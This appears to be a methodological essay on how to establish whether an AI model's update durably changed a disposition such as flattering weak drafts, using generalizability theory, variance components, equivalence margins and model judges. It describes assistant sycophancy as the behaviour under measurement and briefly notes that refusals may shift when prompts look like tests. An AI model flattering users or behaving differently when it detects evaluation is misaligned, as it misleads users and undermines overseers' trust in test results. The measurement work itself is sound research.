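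Suppose a researcher sends an assistant 60 weak drafts and 40 strong ones. The old version reviews all 100 and gives flattering reviews to 30 of the weak drafts, a rate of 30%. The new version declines to review 40 of the weak drafts and gives flattering reviews to 10 of the remaining 20. Among the 60 drafts it reviews, the rate is 17%. The assistant seems much less flattering, even though half of its reviews of weak drafts are still flattering.

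Comparing the versions only on the 60 drafts that both reviewed removes most of this illusion. If the old version had flattered 10 of the same 20 weak authors, both rates would be 17%. That comparison leaves out the other 40 drafts, but the researcher can calculate the limits of their effect. The new version's overall rate would be 50% if it flattered all 40 of those authors and 10% if it flattered none. The original 30% lies between these limits, so the researcher can't tell from the scores alone whether the new version would flatter more or less if it reviewed every draft.

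A refusal is also a behaviour, so if the claim is about what users experience, the researcher should report that the new version declined 40% of the drafts and then describe how it reviewed the rest. Replacing refusals with the average score, or with a neutral 3, would hide the clearest effect of the update.

Refusals may also depend on whether a prompt looks like a test. The unreviewed project *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* reports this relationship in 32,000 responses from six models. If it holds more generally, the answers missing from a study because of refusals will differ from those missing in ordinary use, and retrying a refused prompt until the model answers would make the test even less like ordinary use.

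### What is easier with models

Human studies are often nested because participants don't have time to answer every question for every examiner. Models can usually complete a fully crossed design. Li and colleagues' six-by-six design, with about 50 transcripts in each combination, would be a large undertaking with human judges.

Replicates are also easy to collect from a model. Memory and practice affect them less than they affect a human retest, because a new conversation usually starts with no memory of earlier ones.

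Researchers can make identical copies of a model, which is the largest advantage for testing claims about change. As long as the old version remains available, they can run it beside the new one, even years later, to check whether the examiner has become stricter. They can't do this with a person.

### Whether human traits apply at all

Sühr and colleagues argue that human personality tests can't measure a model's personality. In people, answers to a Big Five inventory form five groups that match the five traits. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 played many characters, none of the models' answers formed these groups. Either the models didn't have personality in the human sense or the test measured something else in them, so their scores can't be interpreted the way human scores are.

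The conclusion about human questionnaires is probably right, and later evidence of response bias supports it. But this argument for it compares the structure of differences between people with the structure of differences between characters played by one model. Given Molenaar's distinction, the two structures could disagree even if models had stable traits of their own. The models tested are also from 2023 or earlier.

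Lin objects that a test can measure an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the scores to vary. Human anxiety involves a body, a persistent self and an experience of time, and nobody has established that language models have these. High reliability can't resolve this objection, because a model could consistently produce anxious sentences without being anxious.

Others think researchers mainly need better instruments. Lin describes several promising ones, including a method that infers values from free text and largely reproduces the structure theory predicts. Another measures a model's positive or negative associations with 5,000 neutral words, and its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model generated. Lin recommends looking for computational analogues of human traits, defined by what they do in a model rather than by human experience.

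Rewriting a questionnaire for models isn't enough, though, since the one Contreras designed for them mostly failed to predict behaviour. Measures of behaviour avoid much of the dispute. A researcher can test whether a new version praises weak drafts more often than the old one without deciding whether either has a personality. To claim that the new version has become more agreeable in the psychologist's sense, she also has to show that praise correlates with the other behaviours that make up agreeableness, and that they form one trait in models.

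## How many observations, and of how many kinds, would establish a durable change?

"The assistant has become more flattering" is too vague to test. A researcher could instead claim that when users ask for an opinion on their own work, the new version's average flattery score is higher than the old version's. This should hold in the app, on the website and through the API, in English, Hindi and Portuguese, on any day this autumn, according to two named judge models. Those conditions are the universe of generalization. Finding no increase in Hindi would be evidence against the claim, but finding none in Swahili wouldn't, because the claim doesn't cover Swahili.

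The researcher should also state how large a change would matter. Suppose she chooses 0.5 points on the seven-point scale. That limit is generous, since the standard deviation of universe scores across the ten unrelated models in the invented flattery study was only 0.45.

Prompts and dates are random facets because the claim covers all the requests and days that the sampled ones represent. Platforms, languages and judges are fixed because the claim is only about those specified. If she wanted to claim that readers in general would notice the flattery, she would have to treat judges as random.

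Both versions have to run on every platform on the same dates. Usually only the developer can arrange this for an app, so an outsider may have to limit the claim to the API.

### A small crossed pilot

In the pilot, each version might respond twice to each of eight prompts in every combination of two platforms, two languages and two dates. If two judges score every response, this gives 256 scores per version.

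The pilot can't estimate every variance component well. With two versions and two platforms, it must estimate the version-by-platform interaction from a single number, the difference between the changes on the two platforms. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from one number runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it. With eight prompts, the corresponding interval runs from a little under half the estimate to about four times it. Testing six versions on three platforms would narrow the version-by-platform interval to between half and three times the estimate, provided the extra versions differ from each other about as much as the two of interest.

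A pilot can also catch faults that would ruin the main study. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected about 350,000 scores from model judges and found that the service forwarding the requests was reusing stored responses. It initially returned identical copies in 99.8% of the cells with repeated calls, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Some judges also returned nothing because the limit on response length was too low for their reasoning.

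Anand also ran a null test like Kaplan's, using two extra sets of responses from each of 12 unchanged systems. The researcher can run the same test on the old version of the assistant.

### Spending 1,080 scores

Suppose the pilot gives these components for the interaction between version and each facet: prompt 0.30, platform 0.10, language 0.05, rater 0.04 and occasion 0.02. The residual is 0.50. As in the basic formula for a change, each component shrinks with the number of conditions sampled, and both versions contribute:

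error variance of the change = 2 × [0.30/prompts + 0.10/platforms + 0.05/languages + 0.04/raters + 0.02/occasions + 0.50/scores]

If all 1,080 scores for each version come from one cell (one prompt, platform, language, rater and date), the error variance is 2 × (0.51 + 0.0005) = 1.02 and the standard error is 1.01 points. Averaging that many scores removes almost all the noise between calls but none of the error from relying on a single cell.

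Thirty prompts, three platforms, three languages, two raters and two occasions also make 1,080 scores. The error variance is then 2 × (0.010 + 0.033 + 0.017 + 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.0005) = 0.18, and the standard error is 0.43. This is the figure for a claim that generalizes over all five facets. If the researcher reports only on those three platforms, the platform component no longer counts as error and the standard error falls to 0.34. Naming more of the conditions reduces it further:

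| What the claim generalizes over | Standard error | Change detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, platforms, languages, raters, occasions | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| Prompts, languages, raters, occasions | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| Prompts, raters, occasions | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Prompts, occasions | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Prompts | 0.14 | 0.4 |

The last column is 2.8 standard errors, the change that would have an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval that excludes zero. The fourth row matches the claim about the app, the website and the API. Even in that row, the study would probably miss a change of 0.3 points.

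The same sum shows where extra money would help. For the broadest claim, using sixty prompts instead of thirty would double the number of scores but lower the standard error only from 0.43 to 0.41. Using six platforms instead of three would also double the number of scores, but would lower the standard error to 0.38. In a crossed design, the number of scores is the product of the numbers of conditions, so a fixed number of scores gives the smallest standard error when each random facet contributes about the same amount of error. For the claim in the fourth row, prompts and occasions each contribute 0.010, so the allocation is already the best one for 1,080 scores. But a third date takes another day and a fourth language requires a translator, so the cheapest design may be less balanced.

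### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes the two versions' quirks are independent, which probably overstates the error for successive versions of one assistant. It also divides the residual by the number of scores, although two judges score each response and its quirks affect both scores. Dividing by the 540 responses instead would make almost no difference.

The omitted higher-order interactions matter more. For example, the new version might flatter more only when users share poems in Hindi, which would be an interaction of version, prompt and language. Five facets form ten pairs. If the interaction of version with each pair had a variance component of 0.05, the standard error would rise from 1.01 to 1.42 for one cell and from 0.43 to 0.54 for the crossed design.

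Interactions of this kind can be large. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, sixteen models scored classroom transcripts on seven aspects of teaching, using three families of prompts. The paper divides the squared gap between those scores and a measure of what the pupils learned. The model's main effect accounted for 7% of the variance and the prompt's for 2%, but the interaction of model, aspect and transcript accounted for 19%, and that of model, prompt and transcript for 14%. With only three families of prompts, the 95% interval for the prompt's share ran from 0 to 58%.

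The formula also treats the variance components as known. Two dates in the main study provide little data for checking the pilot's estimate of the occasion component, so an interval based on 1.96 standard errors is probably too narrow.

### Showing that nothing changed

Suppose the study finds an average change of 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.5. The researcher hasn't shown that the assistant's score increased or that it stayed the same. Failing to find a difference isn't enough to show that an update was harmless, because a very small study can easily miss a real change.

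In an *equivalence test*, the null hypothesis is that the change is at least as large as a margin set in advance, here 0.5 points, rather than that there is no change. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase of 0.5 or more and the other to rule out a decrease of 0.5 or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, she can conclude that any change is smaller than the margin. Both succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5.

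Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin for equivalence. Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the problems were answered correctly only by one version and 8.5% only by the other. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 percentage points would have taken 2,730 problems.

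That figure is probably too low. Singh's formula sets the margin at 1.64 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors to aim for 80% power when the true difference is zero. But both tests have to succeed, and the estimate can miss in either direction, so actual power is about 60%. The correct multiplier is 1.64 + 1.28 = 2.93, which raises the requirement to about 3,780 problems.

For the flattery claim, a margin of 0.5 therefore requires a standard error of 0.5/2.93 = 0.17. The design with 1,080 scores per version has a standard error of 0.20 and a power of 59%. Testing on five dates instead of two would raise the scores per version to 2,700 and the power to 81%. If the claim generalized to other languages and judges, the original design could show equivalence only within about one point.

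Tighter margins quickly increase the number of observations needed. In Singh's setting, where only the test items vary, halving the margin requires four times as many items. In the flattery study, prompts and dates both contribute error, so a tighter margin requires more of both. A margin of 0.25 would take about 170 prompts and eleven dates, or 33,660 scores per version.

Researchers have justified their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between annotators. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points, because the groups of models it compares differ by 30 to 48, and repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support,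 as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, so that readers can decide whether it is small. With an observed change of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.17, that margin would be 0.38 points.

An equivalence result covers only the conditions sampled to compute its interval. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a system built on one GPT model was equivalent to another model within 5 points over 635 test rules. The researchers ran each system once at temperature zero and acknowledge that the interval excludes variation between runs and between prompt wordings.

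### A decision rule and a table of results

The researcher should write down her rule for claiming a durable increase before collecting the main data. The rule could require the 95% interval for the average change to be above zero, both overall and separately for each of the three platforms, three languages and two judges. Since every interval has to be above zero, she doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. She would need a correction if she later singled out one platform because its result looked striking.

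The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.21 for the change on one platform and 0.20 for the average change across all three. The two are close because both estimates depend on the same prompts and dates. Interactions among version, prompt and platform would make the one-platform estimate less precise.

The rule should also specify how to count refusals and what to do if a judge fails. On every date, the judges should rescore a fixed set of old responses to show whether their standards have drifted.

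| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Flattery rises on every platform, in every language and for both judges | The model has durably changed within the stated range |
| It rises in the app but not on the website or through the API | A change on one platform, caused by its settings or by how the new weights respond to them |
| It rises on every platform, but only for creative work | A change in one context, which supports only a claim about that context |
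| Only one judge reports a rise, or the fixed set of old responses scores higher than before | The rater may explain the change |
| Both versions become more flattering between dates, and the fixed set doesn't score higher | The service or its settings changed, regardless of the update |
| The 95% interval excludes zero but lies within ±0.5 | A real change that is too small to matter by the stated standard |
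| The 90% interval lies within ±0.5 overall and in each of the eight conditions | No change as large as 0.5 within the stated range |
| The interval includes zero and extends beyond 0.5 | No demonstrated change, and no demonstrated equivalence |

A difference between two scores can be statistically significant yet small enough for the scores to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, sets an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Four models had statistically significant differences between their scores in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points.

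An average change near zero can also result from changes in opposite directions that cancel out. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. An assistant might likewise flatter poets more and accountants less after an update. The researcher should report how many prompts had higher scores and how many had lower scores, as well as the average change.

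### Total evaluation error

Most large studies of dispositions now depend on model judges, and their published error bars usually reflect only the number of test items. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts generalizability theory to such studies in a framework called *total evaluation error*. For N items, V wordings of the instruction, M judges and R repeated calls, the variance of the average score is

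σ²(I)/N + σ²(P)/V + σ²(J)/M + σ²(IP)/(NV) + σ²(IJ)/(NM) + σ²(PJ)/(VM) + σ²(c)/(NVM) + σ²(r)/(NVMR)

I stands for items, P for wordings and J for judges. The term c covers higher-order interactions, and r covers noise between calls. The full version has two more terms, for the interactions of temperature with items and with wordings. A conventional error bar includes roughly the first term, so the error bar keeps shrinking as the number of items grows, while the terms for wording and judge stay the same size.

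The framework assumes that repeated calls and wordings are exchangeable, that effects are additive with no large interactions among three or more factors, and that the random effects are independent with means of zero. In simulations that broke these assumptions in four ways, the bias was at most 9%.

Wordings are exchangeable only if they keep the task and the answer format the same. Messing tested five wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. One of them left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ended before giving an answer. Messing excluded that wording, and prompt wording then accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. If Messing had kept it and marked the incomplete responses as wrong, prompt wording would have accounted for 70%.

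Projections from the framework can save a lot of money. On 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repeated calls would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

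Messing's validation used two other datasets. On MMLU, where the answer key gives the true accuracy, using the projections to allocate calls roughly halved the error at large budgets. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' responses, conventional 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. The new intervals contained it at least 95% of the time. But the target was the average over the same three judges and five wordings, so this test shows that the intervals allow for the choice among those configurations, not that the average is correct. Averaging also raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% with rating scales and from 68.3% to 69.6% with direct comparisons, which gives the average some independent support.

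The evidence for the projections is weaker on Chatbot Arena. The types of conversation with larger projected gains in precision also tended to have larger gains in agreement, but there were only four types. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded Messing's salary for the work.

The framework's main gap for claims about change is that it omits the interaction between judge and tested model, so it can't detect a judge that misreads the new version's style. Messing does estimate a similar interaction, between the model and the scaffold around it, for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents. The published error bars separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but they separated none after Messing added this interaction.

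### How uncertain a projected number can be

*The Dice Roll Method* gives a simple rule for how often to repeat a question when counting the brands that a chatbot recommends. The object of measurement is a cell, meaning one question put to one model. With n calls per cell, the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²(cell) / [σ²(cell) + σ²(e)/n]

A G of 0.80 requires n = 4σ²(e)/σ²(cell). For five versions of a question about Valentine's gifts put to Gemini, the variance components are about 0.006 for cells and 0.082 for the residual, so n is 56 calls.

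The estimate of 56 calls is very uncertain. Dmitrij Żatuchin, who wrote the protocol, resampled the five cells 2,000 times and recalculated the number each time. The lower 95% bound was 19 calls. There was no finite upper bound, because the rule divides by the cell component, which was zero in 35% of the resamples. If the five questions produce the same average number of brands, no number of calls can reliably tell them apart.

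For 250 different questions put to three models, the same rule requires only one call, because the questions differ so much in how many brands they elicit that a single call has a coefficient of 0.84.

An earlier version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers, such as 10 to 12 calls for a confirmatory study. Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they were based on reliability figures from synthetic data. The current advice is to run a pilot of about ten calls per cell and apply the rule to the result. Żatuchin's company sells a product that uses the protocol.

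The projections were tested 39 times on three datasets from other research groups. In 37 of the tests, variance components from the first ten calls predicted the reliability of averages over a given number of calls to within 0.05. Only ten tests, all on one dataset, projected beyond the first ten calls, to averages over 20 or 50. All 39 used the same questions and models as those first calls, so they provide little evidence about whether a pilot can predict how much results will vary across new prompts or platforms. That is harder to predict because a pilot usually includes so few prompts or platforms. Hung's projection of about 38 instruments has the same weakness.

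### Why there is no standard number

How many observations are needed depends partly on which raters the claim covers. Anand had nine model judges score 42 systems' responses to open-ended questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. With thirty questions, reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take 25 judges. The nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. When only the six current judges were analyzed, the requirement fell to five.

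The number of judges needed also depends on how they score. In a separate comparison on matched material, Anand replaced a generic instruction with MT-Bench's own, which has a wider scale and supplies reference answers for some questions. This cut the number required from 18 to three. When judges chose the better of two responses, one judge was enough, though this test covered only 11 systems. Systems also won 8.6 percentage points more often when their response came first, so a study of this kind has to show each pair in both orders. The work is a single-author preprint, and its judges came from only two developers, so other panels could give quite different numbers.

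More questions can't always make up for too few judges. With one judge, the coefficient can't exceed σ²(M)/[σ²(M) + σ²(MJ)], where M is the system and MJ is the interaction between system and judge. For the nine judges and the generic instruction, that limit was 0.60.

The number of calls needed also depends on the purpose of the study. In the brand audit, one call per cell is enough to tell 250 different questions apart. Detecting a large difference between two versions of a single question takes 15 to 25 calls per version, according to Żatuchin's simulations.

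The flattery study needed thirty prompts, three platforms, three languages, two judges and five dates for a margin of 0.5. If the version-by-prompt variance component were 0.10 instead of 0.30, ten prompts would give the same precision, and if it were 0.60, the study would need sixty. The researcher can't know the component's size until she has run a pilot on these two versions. Whatever the sizes of the components, each facet that the claim generalizes over needs at least two conditions.
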